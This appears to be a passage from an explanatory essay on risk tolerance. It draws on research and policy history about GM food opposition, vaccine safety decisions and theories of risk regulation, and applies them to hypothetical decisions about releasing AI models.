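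*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) quotes a 2012 statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that every respected organisation that had examined the evidence had found GM ingredients no riskier to eat than conventional ones. Reviews of environmental effects also found no meaningful extra risk. 88 per cent of the association's members told Pew that GM food was safe to eat, but only 37 per cent of the American public did. Europeans were more wary than Americans.

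Researchers have blamed this gap on ignorance, moral conviction, a lack of benefits, and distrust of companies and governments. For Europe, the evidence for the last two is the strongest.

### Do opponents know less?

Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods*, asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then tested them with 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The strongest opponents scored lowest on the test, even though they rated their understanding of GM food highest.

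The difference in knowledge was modest. Scores could range from −45 to 45, and they fell by an average of 1.35 points for each step up a seven-point scale of opposition, so the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no objection. In the team's French and German samples, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. In a larger European survey, the link was clear in 20 of 25 countries, but the correlations for France and Germany were only −0.16 and −0.18, so knowledge accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in opposition in those two countries.

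Overconfidence isn't limited to badly informed people or to opponents. A British survey, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023), found that strong supporters of genetic science were also especially sure they understood it, and they were right. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that consumers who overestimated their knowledge tended to be better educated than others, and saw more risk and less benefit in GM food.

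Fernbach and colleagues also have evidence that most American opponents worry about harm. In another of their surveys, 73 per cent gave food safety or health as their main reason, and extreme opponents gave it more often than moderate ones. The question asked for only one main reason, so many of these people may have had moral or political objections too. Still, at least some people who talk about risk really are worried about it.

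### Would any benefit change their minds?

Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that 64 per cent opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71 per cent agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Psychologists call such a conviction a protected value, one that a person refuses to trade for other benefits. Carla has a low tolerance for AI risk, but a large enough benefit would persuade her to accept it, whereas no benefit would persuade an absolute opponent.

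Absolute answers are even more common in France and Germany than in the United States. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found that 93 per cent of French opponents, 87 per cent of German opponents and 81 per cent of American opponents said the consequences made no difference.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, doubt that people mean this literally. Someone who believes GM food causes cancer can't easily imagine a version with great benefits and hardly any risk, so they may answer about the food they think exists. Gray and Schein reanalysed the 2013 data and found that absolute opponents who saw more risk wanted more restrictions. This link was stronger among absolute opponents than among other participants, although people who truly ignored consequences should show no link. Perceived risk also predicted absolute opponents' support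 for restrictions far better than disgust, which Scott's team had suggested helps to explain absolute opposition.

The original researchers rejected the criticism in a reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. The correlation can't settle the dispute, because people who dislike GM food on principle may come to see it as dangerous, as the affect heuristic would predict. A better test would be to convince absolute opponents that a crop was safe and see whether they still opposed it.

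The survey question does seem to overstate how many people object to GM food for reasons other than harm, though. Scott and colleagues asked the same question about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72 per cent of participants gave absolute answers. Most of them presumably object to that fishing because of the harm it does, so some of the people who reject GM food "no matter what" probably also have a harm in mind.

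### What was it for?

Many Europeans saw no point in GM food. The first GM crops made it easier for farmers to control weeds and insects, but gave shoppers no benefit they could see or taste. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) analysed a 1999 survey in 17 European countries that asked whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed a risk to future generations. The table covers the 4,524 people who took a side on both questions.

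| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share of sample (%) | Share of group supporting GM food (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14 | 81 |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62 | 17 |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6 | 27 |

These figures allow a rough comparison that Gaskell and colleagues do not make. About 33 per cent of the sample supported GM food. If a campaign convinced everyone that it was safe, and people then supported it at the same rate as those who already saw no risk, support would rise to 44 per cent. If the campaign instead convinced everyone of the benefits and left their views on risk unchanged, support would rise to 58 per cent.

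The calculation assumes that beliefs cause support, although people may also deny the benefits of something they already dislike. But Gaskell's team found another sign that benefits matter more than risks. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food was beneficial, those who saw the most risk were much less supportive than those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, this difference in support was less than half as large. The team suggests that people who see no benefit hardly consider the risk.

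They compare GM food with mobile phones, which people kept buying despite widely reported fears of brain damage, because phones were useful. In the same survey, 69 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Europeans thought GM food was useful, which may help explain why Americans accepted it more readily.

Like Dev, who saw little use in the AI model, people who refuse GM food because they see no benefit in it aren't making a mistake about probability.

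### Who decided?

Gaskell and colleagues also describe the results, published in 2001, of discussion groups in ten European countries. Participants rarely used the word "risk" in the scientific sense. They asked why anyone needed to change food that was already good, whether regulators could keep up, and whether they could trust government and industry. They were generally positive about medical uses of the same science.

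Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues reported similar questions the same year from 55 focus groups in five countries. Participants wanted to know who had decided to develop GM crops, who would profit, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They did not demand zero risk, but they doubted official reassurances, often because of mad cow disease. The British government had insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. Later that year, GM soya reached Europe unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it.

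Focus groups are too small to show how common a view is. In 2003 the British government held a national debate called "GM Nation?", which included hundreds of local meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and over nine in ten thought profit drove the technology more than the public interest did.

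But anyone could take part, and people with strong views were the most likely to turn up. When Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues surveyed a representative sample soon afterwards, 36 per cent opposed GM food and 13 per cent supported it, while most of the rest took neither side. The debate's organisers had foreseen this problem and separately recruited 77 people who had no involvement in the issue. After two meetings and some reading, they saw more potential benefits but were also more worried. They shared much of the activists' distrust of government and companies. So the open meetings exaggerated how many people opposed GM crops, but were a better guide to why people opposed them.

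### Bans, labels and opt-outs

From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops because a group of national governments blocked approvals, though no law required this de facto moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals unduly. The panel also ruled against bans in six EU countries because they were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe. Under the trade rules at issue, a country could defend a ban with evidence of danger but not with its citizens' dislike of corporate control. Governments therefore had a reason to present every objection as a risk.

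Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farming policy or social and economic effects, so they no longer have to claim that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, used this opt-out within months. It doesn't cover imports, though, and European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of GM soya.

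Labels let individuals choose instead. Since 2004, EU law has required them on food with GM ingredients, but not on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed. Most supermarkets responded by dropping GM ingredients, so shoppers who would have bought them lost that option.

Companies feared that a label would look like a warning, and *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (2025) cites research in which consumers valued food less when a label disclosed GM ingredients. But Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after Vermont became the first American state to require labels in 2016, general opposition to GM food there fell by 19 per cent relative to the rest of the country, perhaps because people felt they had more control. Vermont is one small state, however, and a federal law soon replaced its rule. The national label uses the word "bioengineered", which was much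 less familiar to the public than "GM", so it is less useful to people who want to choose.

Gene editing has reopened the argument. It can make small, precise changes that are often indistinguishable from natural mutations, but in 2018 the EU's top court ruled that the older GM law covered the new techniques. The EU changed the law in June 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that plants with limited changes that could have come from conventional breeding will be exempt from most GM rules. More heavily altered plants will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and countries may ban their cultivation. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028.

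The reform makes sense if safety is the only concern, because a plant that breeders could have produced conventionally should be no more dangerous than one bred that way. It offers less to someone who objects to gene editing itself. Seed bags will carry a label but food from the lightly edited plants will not, so Austria's GM-free food industry complains of lost consumer choice in ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026). Organic farmers are not allowed to use the plants, so buying organic will remain one way to avoid them. Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders have challenged the law in the EU's courts, as the campaign site GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (2026).

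Strict safety rules may even have added to something people objected to, the power of large multinationals. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), who support the reform, write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that EU approval for a GM crop often costs tens of millions of euros. Only large multinationals can afford that.

### What did delay cost?

Europeans had plenty of other food, so they lost little by refusing GM food, but other people may have lost a great deal. Golden Rice contains genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade.

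That figure depends on how many families would have eaten the rice and how much good it would have done. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that the rice could save India between about 200,000 and 1.4 million healthy years of life each year. Technical problems, as well as opposition, delayed the crop. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and some later ones yielded poorly in field trials. The Philippines approved the crop for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents sued. Even a small fraction of the loss Wesseler and Zilberman estimated would be serious, and it would fall mostly on children who had no say in the matter.

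### What a safety threshold leaves unanswered

Suppose an AI company proved that its new model had less than a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. That should satisfy Ben, who objected only to the size of the risk. A novelist whose books the company used for training without permission would still object. So would someone who thinks a few companies are gaining too much power, or who believes that a machine should not comfort the dying. A company that responds with more safety tests has misunderstood these objections, which are about consent, power and meaning.

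These objections need other remedies, such as paying the novelist, limiting the companies' power or guaranteeing patients a human carer. Labels and national opt-outs would help less than they did with GM food, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophic AI accident. Not every objection deserves a veto, and Golden Rice shows that refusing a technology can hurt people who never objected to it. But a government has to understand an objection before it can weigh it against such losses.

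## What do vaccines show about accepting rare harms?

When a company releases a risky AI model, cautious people have to live with a danger they would have refused. With vaccines, cautious people are often the ones who endanger others. For example, a parent who refuses the measles vaccine for fear of a rare side effect endangers babies who are too young to get it. More children would die if the most cautious parent's risk tolerance governed everyone.

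A population can prevent measles outbreaks only if very few people refuse the vaccine. Without any immunity in the population, one infected person infects about 15 others. An outbreak shrinks only when each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case, so more than 14 in 15 people, or 93 per cent, must be immune. Two doses protect about 97 per cent of those who receive them, so about 96 per cent of people need the vaccine. That leaves about four in 100 who can go without it, including babies and people whose immune systems are too weak for it.

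### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe an experiment they published in 1990. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

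Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10, but most participants gave a figure well below 9. Their average was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

A parent whose limit is 5 wants the vaccine to prevent two deaths for each one it causes. Ana's ten-to-one rule is stricter, but it protects people who did not choose the risk and may gain nothing from it. In the experiment, by contrast, the child put at risk by the vaccine is also the one it protects from the flu.

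Two variations suggest why participants were reluctant to vaccinate. Their reluctance fell sharply when they learned that the children the vaccine killed would have died of flu anyway. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) reports that it grew when they learned that some children belonged to a high-risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group.

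Real parents may behave similarly. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues studied subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who refused the vaccine were more likely to show omission bias in an imaginary case. They were also more likely to believe the vaccine was more dangerous than going without it, so many of them disagreed about the size of the risk, as Ben does.

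Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute both that earlier research showed a general reluctance to vaccinate and that such reluctance would be a bias. Most of their participants chose to vaccinate when vaccinating and not vaccinating carried equal risk, and participants' expected regret helped predict their choices. In 2022, Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, though the size of the effect varied widely. The evidence for omission bias in moral judgment is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains why parents refuse vaccines.

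### The rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The United States licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998. By July 1999 officials had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. That month the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine. In October the CDC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated babies.

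Rotavirus rarely killed American children, because hospitals could treat the dehydration it caused. It killed 20 to 60 a year, out of about four million births, so vaccinating a million children would have prevented at most 5 to 15 deaths, along with many hospital stays. The vaccine would also have caused about 100 bowel blockages, most of which American doctors could treat.

The balance was very different in poor countries. Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed 440,000 children a year, or about one child in 293 by the age of five. That is about 3,400 deaths per million children. Even if every bowel blockage were fatal, a vaccine that prevented only half of these deaths would save 1,700 children per million, 17 times the number it would kill, which would satisfy Ana's ten-to-one rule.

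Some doctors and ethicists argued that poor countries should still be able to use RotaShield. But health officials there were reluctant to give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe for their own. Two replacements were on sale by 2006, after trials that each involved more than 60,000 babies. The World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination worldwide in 2009.

Nobody knows how many children died because of the withdrawal, since poor countries might not have been able to afford RotaShield. If it had reached a tenth of the world's children and halved their risk of dying from rotavirus, it would have prevented about 22,000 deaths a year. The American decision is defensible for American children, and the large trials that followed led to safer vaccines, but its worst effects were on children in other countries, for whom the committee was not responsible.

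### One vaccine, several right answers

In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare but often serious blood clots. The EU's medicines regulator concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of the countries resumed using it, many only for older people. On 13 April, American agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six similar cases in nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later, having found 15 cases, all in women, 13 of whom were under 50.

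That April, the Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that worked on communicating risk, compared the clots AstraZeneca's vaccine might cause with the intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. The table gives its figures per 100,000 people. Low infection means roughly the British rate in March 2021, and high infection means the rate at the peak of the preceding winter, which was about ten times higher.

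| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low infection | Admissions prevented, high infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

For people in their twenties, the clots caused by the vaccine would have outnumbered the admissions it prevented when infection rates were low. When rates were high, the vaccine would have prevented about six admissions per clot. For people in their sixties, it would have prevented about 70 admissions per clot even when rates were low.

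No limit based only on harm could have given the right answer for people in their twenties at both infection rates. A rule banning the vaccine for any age group in which it caused more than one clot per 100,000 people would have excluded them even at the peak, when the vaccine was six times as likely to help them as to harm them. Raising the limit to two clots would have allowed the vaccine for them even at the lower rate, when it did more harm than good.

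These figures leave out the infections that vaccination prevents in other people, and they compare clots with intensive care admissions, which are not equally bad. They also compare the vaccine with no vaccine, but Britain had other vaccines, so it offered under-30s an alternative from April and under-40s from May. Denmark stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether. Its health authority said that the epidemic was under control, that most of the people at greatest risk had already had a vaccine and that other vaccines were available. Danish officials could accept the European regulator's estimate of the risk and still reach a different decision.

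Other countries had fewer choices. The Democratic Republic of the Congo delayed its vaccination campaign after the European pauses, then gave up 1.3 million of its 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses because it could not use them before they expired.

### Did the pauses damage confidence?

Confidence in the affected vaccines fell sharply around the time of the pauses. In YouGov polls, the share of people who thought AstraZeneca's vaccine was safe fell between February and March 2021 from 54 to 36 per cent in Italy and from 59 to 38 per cent in Spain. In April, a poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, found that 46 per cent of adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with about 70 per cent for Pfizer's and Moderna's.

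There is less sign of damage to vaccination in general. In KFF's polls, the share of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61 per cent in March to 64 per cent in April. Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and colleagues found that Danes also remained willing to be vaccinated.

None of these polls can separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the clots. If regulators had not paused the vaccine, newspapers would still have reported the deaths, and people might have lost confidence in the regulators too. In an experiment, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing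 to take the vaccine.

### Worldviews and compulsory vaccines

Opinions of vaccines also depend on who argues for them and whether they are compulsory. Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. When American states considered requiring the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls, opponents said it was unsafe and would encourage early sex.

Kahan and colleagues tested the role of worldviews in this dispute in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans, published in 2010. Some participants read no arguments, some read arguments from both sides, and others read the same arguments attributed to fictional experts whose photographs and book titles suggested particular values. Hierarchical individualists saw more risk in the vaccine than egalitarian communitarians did, and reading both sides widened the gap. The gap was widest when the experts argued the side people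 would expect from their values, and it narrowed when the experts argued the opposite side.

Kahan later argued that the conflict was avoidable. Most states had required the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren with little controversy, even though hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted. The HPV vaccine's manufacturer lobbied state legislatures for mandates, so many parents first heard of the vaccine through a political dispute instead of from their child's doctor. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested the effects of arguments and experts, not the history of the two vaccines.

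In March 2021, researchers surveyed 594 Americans online about COVID-19 vaccination. People with individualist or hierarchical values saw more risk and less benefit in the vaccine and were less supportive of a government mandate. Lower perceived benefit helped explain their opposition to a mandate, but higher perceived risk did not. Much of the opposition therefore resembled Dev's objection that the AI model offers too little.

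The published coefficients also allow a rough estimate of how much opposition was unrelated to beliefs about the vaccine's effects. Beliefs about benefit account for 0.24 of the link between individualism and opposition to the mandate, and 0.46 remains after accounting for beliefs about both benefit and risk. So about two-thirds of the link may reflect a dislike of compulsion itself. For hierarchical values, the comparable share is under half. The sample was not representative, and a one-time survey cannot show that values caused the opposition. But the pattern makes sense, because someone can think a vaccine is excellent and still believe the government has no right to require it.

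### The American vaccine committee since 2025

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. Kennedy (2025) said in *HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* that he did so to avoid conflicts of interest. His department also complained that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, which would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that Kennedy's statement gave no details of any conflicts among the dismissed members.

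In September 2025, Kennedy's new appointees to ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee, voted against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In toddlers, the combined injection causes about one more fever-related seizure per 2,500 first doses than separate injections do. These seizures are frightening but rarely cause lasting harm. ACIP had known about this risk since 2009, when it preferred separate injections for the first dose but let parents choose the combined one. The new members removed that choice even though the estimated risk had not risen, so their decision mostly reflected a lower tolerance for the risk.

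The CDC went much further in January 2026, when it cut the number of immunisations it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. It left the decision on others, including rotavirus vaccination, to parents and doctors. According to Newsday, the administration relied on a health department study that found the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than many peer nations.

The comparison with other countries has some merit, since Denmark recommends fewer vaccines and its children are healthy. But Denmark also gives everyone medical care and tests nearly all pregnant women for hepatitis B, so the same schedule may leave more children unprotected in the United States. A vaccine's benefit depends on the health care around it, which is also why RotaShield could be a good choice in a country with few hospitals and a bad one in Ohio.

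The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, blocked the January cuts and set aside the new committee's votes. The administration appealed only the ban on the appointees, arguing that it left ACIP unable to meet. At a hearing in October, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained in his order why blocking the appointees was justified.

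President Trump also tried to change the recommendations through two orders. The first, in May, directed the CDC to align its policy with the January study, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. The second, in August, sought to have children receive their vaccines at separate visits and to replace the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with single ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) defends the second order as a way to maximise parental choice and give Americans better medical advice. Georgetown CCF's *New Executive Order Undermines Child Health* (2026) objects that replacing the combined vaccine could take up to a decade. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) expects little immediate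 effect, because courts have blocked similar changes and states are increasingly setting their own policies.

The dispute has also stopped routine work. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine that had done well in tests on older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped. Decisions on an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak were also pending, according to a November article in IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Its publisher, the Infectious Diseases Society of America, is one of the groups that sued. Medical societies have issued their own advice, but one of their leaders called this a "Band-Aid" because they lack the committee's resources.

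Both sides say they are protecting public trust. In KFF's polls, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63 per cent in September 2023 to about half in autumn 2025. The decline began before Kennedy took office, and replacing the committee had not reversed it.

### From vaccines to AI

Omission bias gives regulators a reason to overlook any deaths that result from holding back an AI model, because the public will blame them for an accident they allowed but rarely for delaying a discovery. The comparison with vaccines can mislead, because rotavirus researchers had counted the deaths and tested the vaccine on thousands of babies, whereas a developer who says a model will cure diseases is usually making a forecast.

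Different populations may also need different rules for AI. A medical chatbot that makes more mistakes than a Danish doctor might still save lives in a district with no doctor, and an American ban could discourage officials there from using it. This argument applies only to harms confined to the users, and not to a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

Vaccine regulators could also act after only a few cases of harm. They stopped the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of blood clots in seven million doses, which prevented further clots. But an AI catastrophe might come without milder cases first, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download.

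The committee's troubles are relevant to the bills in Congress that would create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. Experts whom a minister can dismiss may apply a different risk tolerance after each election. Murphy's ruling shows that a law on appointments can restrain a minister, but it also left the country without a working committee. An AI committee that could not meet would block every model, however useful, if developers needed its approval before each release, but would block none if they could release models unless it objected.

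## Whose risk tolerance should count?

The dispute over the American vaccine committee is about who may set a risk tolerance for everyone else. Scholars have variously argued that this should be up to expert agencies, the public, the people whom the danger would affect, or companies and their customers. These positions are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical AI release.

Suppose a new model would lead to medicines that save 20 million lives over ten years, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, in which case nobody gets the medicines. On average, releasing the model would save 19.8 million lives and cause 1 million deaths. That is almost 20 lives saved for each expected death, which is enough for Ana, who demands ten, but not for Carla, who demands 50.

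In practice, people would dispute the 1 per cent figure. Some specialists would put the chance far higher, while the writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. But accepting the figure for now shows what else divides people.

### The case for experts

The best-known argument for expert control comes from *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (Breyer, 1995), first published in 1993, a year before Stephen Breyer joined the US Supreme Court. Zubler (1994) describes some of its examples in a review. One clean-up in New Hampshire cost an extra $9.3 million so that children could safely eat the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, although no children were eating soil at the swampy site. A rule on aircraft cabin fires cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, compared with $4.2 billion for a rule on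 hazardous waste. A sewage rule meant to save one life every five years would have caused two cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged people to burn the waste.

Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which a frightened public presses Congress to act, Congress passes strict but inconsistent laws, and the poor results frighten the public further. He proposed that a small, prestigious group of civil servants, protected from political pressure, set priorities across government.

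In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), economist Timur Kuran and law professor Cass Sunstein tried to explain how fear can grow without new evidence. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. In what Kuran and Sunstein call an "availability cascade", some people adopt a fear because others seem to hold it, and others hide their doubts to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of fear then makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person.

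Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Residents began campaigning in 1978, and alarming health studies, which other scientists later discredited, made national news. In 1980 a panel reviewed the evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but President Carter still ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress then created a national clean-up programme and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money could have saved many lives elsewhere, at a time when tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year.

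Love Canal may be a less clear case of public error than they thought. In 2011, state researchers reported that more babies than expected had been born prematurely there before the evacuation, though the excess was barely larger than chance could explain.

There is better evidence that frightened people ignore probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that people offered to pay about the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk was ten times larger. If people respond to AI in the same way, they might object as strongly to a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe as to a 1 per cent chance. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, warns that people may also treat a real risk as if it did not exist. If reassurance about AI spreads from person to person, it could be as misleading as fear that spreads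 the same way.

At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already answered this criticism in his book, arguing that elected politicians delegate countless decisions anyway, and that Congress and voters could check one group with published criteria more easily than many agencies making separate choices.

That is a good answer on accountability, but it does not show that experts should choose the criteria, and Kuran and Sunstein don't think they should. They want officials to defer to scientists on facts and democracies to make the value judgments. They accept that citizens who have thought about it may prefer to regulate coal plants first, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives. In the medical case, their experts could supply the figures of 1 per cent and 20 million lives, but could not choose between Ana's rate and Carla's.

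### What a death count leaves out

Psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff gave the public a larger role. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that lay people sometimes lack information, but their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts usually omit. A 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, lists some of these concerns, including whether a danger could wipe out a whole community, make a place uninhabitable or harm some people more than others.

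Regulators could include such concerns in their calculations. *Understanding Hazards and Risks* explains that a single measure of risk can be inadequate for people who think some victims deserve special protection. Analysts can instead report each kind of harm separately or give some harms extra weight. In 1984, Fischhoff and two colleagues proposed such a method and showed that the choice of weights can change which energy technology looks most dangerous, so an analyst who counts only deaths has also made a choice about values.

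For the medical model, a regulator who counted each death in a catastrophe as two ordinary deaths would still approve the release. The decision would change only if each counted as about 20. Someone who opposes the release must therefore either give deaths in a catastrophe at least that much weight or have another reason.

Kuran and Sunstein object that the public's seemingly richer idea of risk often comes from misinformation and social pressure. They argue that regulators should not let people die to satisfy a concern that disappears once someone learns the facts. Slovic and Fischhoff's defenders can accept this and ask regulators to use the concerns that remain after people learn the facts. The two sides are then fairly close, disagreeing only about how much of the public's fear would remain.

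Some AI harms are hard to put in numbers. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that the greatest risks of AI concern concepts such as fairness and justice, which mean different things to different people and in different places. He would rather have those affected discuss such risks than let programmers reduce them to a formula, even though the results would be less predictable. This makes sense for software that screens job applicants but is less helpful for a catastrophe, where people who ignore probabilities could treat a 1 per cent chance like one in a million.

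### Mistakes or values?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein again blamed many public fears on mental shortcuts and proposed giving more power to insulated experts. Dan Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil replied in *Fear of Democracy* (Braman et al., 2006) that many apparent errors express people's values. They argued that expert cost-benefit analysis therefore corrects mistakes but also separates the law from citizens' ideas of a good society.

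Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, gives nuclear waste as an example. Some people think it is wrong to leave toxic waste to future generations. An economist does not answer their objection by factoring in the chance that those generations will find a solution. Similarly, someone might accept every number in the case and still oppose the medical model because it would give one company enormous power over health care.

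In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein replied that people who fear the wrong things are often wrong about the facts, and that cultural influence works partly through the same mental shortcuts. He argued that a government should respect its citizens' values but not their blunders. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic responded that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views of risk as failures of reasoning.

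The exchange led to an experiment, as Kahan recalled in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). If hasty thinking caused these conflicts, people who were good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to read it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, the people who were best with numbers were the most divided along political lines, because they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. If the finding holds up, giving decisions to better reasoners would not by itself remove the influence of values.

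Kahan admits that the values behind a fear can be unjust. Some patients accept the ordinary dangers of surgery but want to know whether their surgeon has HIV, and he suspects that this partly expresses contempt for the people they associate with AIDS. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) also offers a defence of his opponent, which is that regulators who discuss only costs and benefits may keep safety law from becoming a fight over whose way of life the state endorses. He is unsure whether this defence succeeds.

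Kahan is right that a regulator should not dismiss the objection about the company's power as a mistake about probability. But his theory does not show whether the objection is correct or whether it matters more than the patients' lives.

### Must the people at risk agree?

All these approaches allow a large enough benefit to some people to justify a risk to others. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead proposed, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), that everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, not to be exposed to risk by other people. On this view, a cure for a patient in Boston does not automatically justify endangering a farmer in Malawi who will never receive it.

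If anyone could veto any risk to themselves, almost all activity would stop, because even driving to work endangers strangers. One objector among 8 billion people could block the medical model, even though the patients who would die without its medicines have not agreed to go without them.

Hansson proposes allowing a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people gain from living in a society with cars. This rule does not require giving anyone a veto, but it also does not allow a risk just because the total benefit is large.

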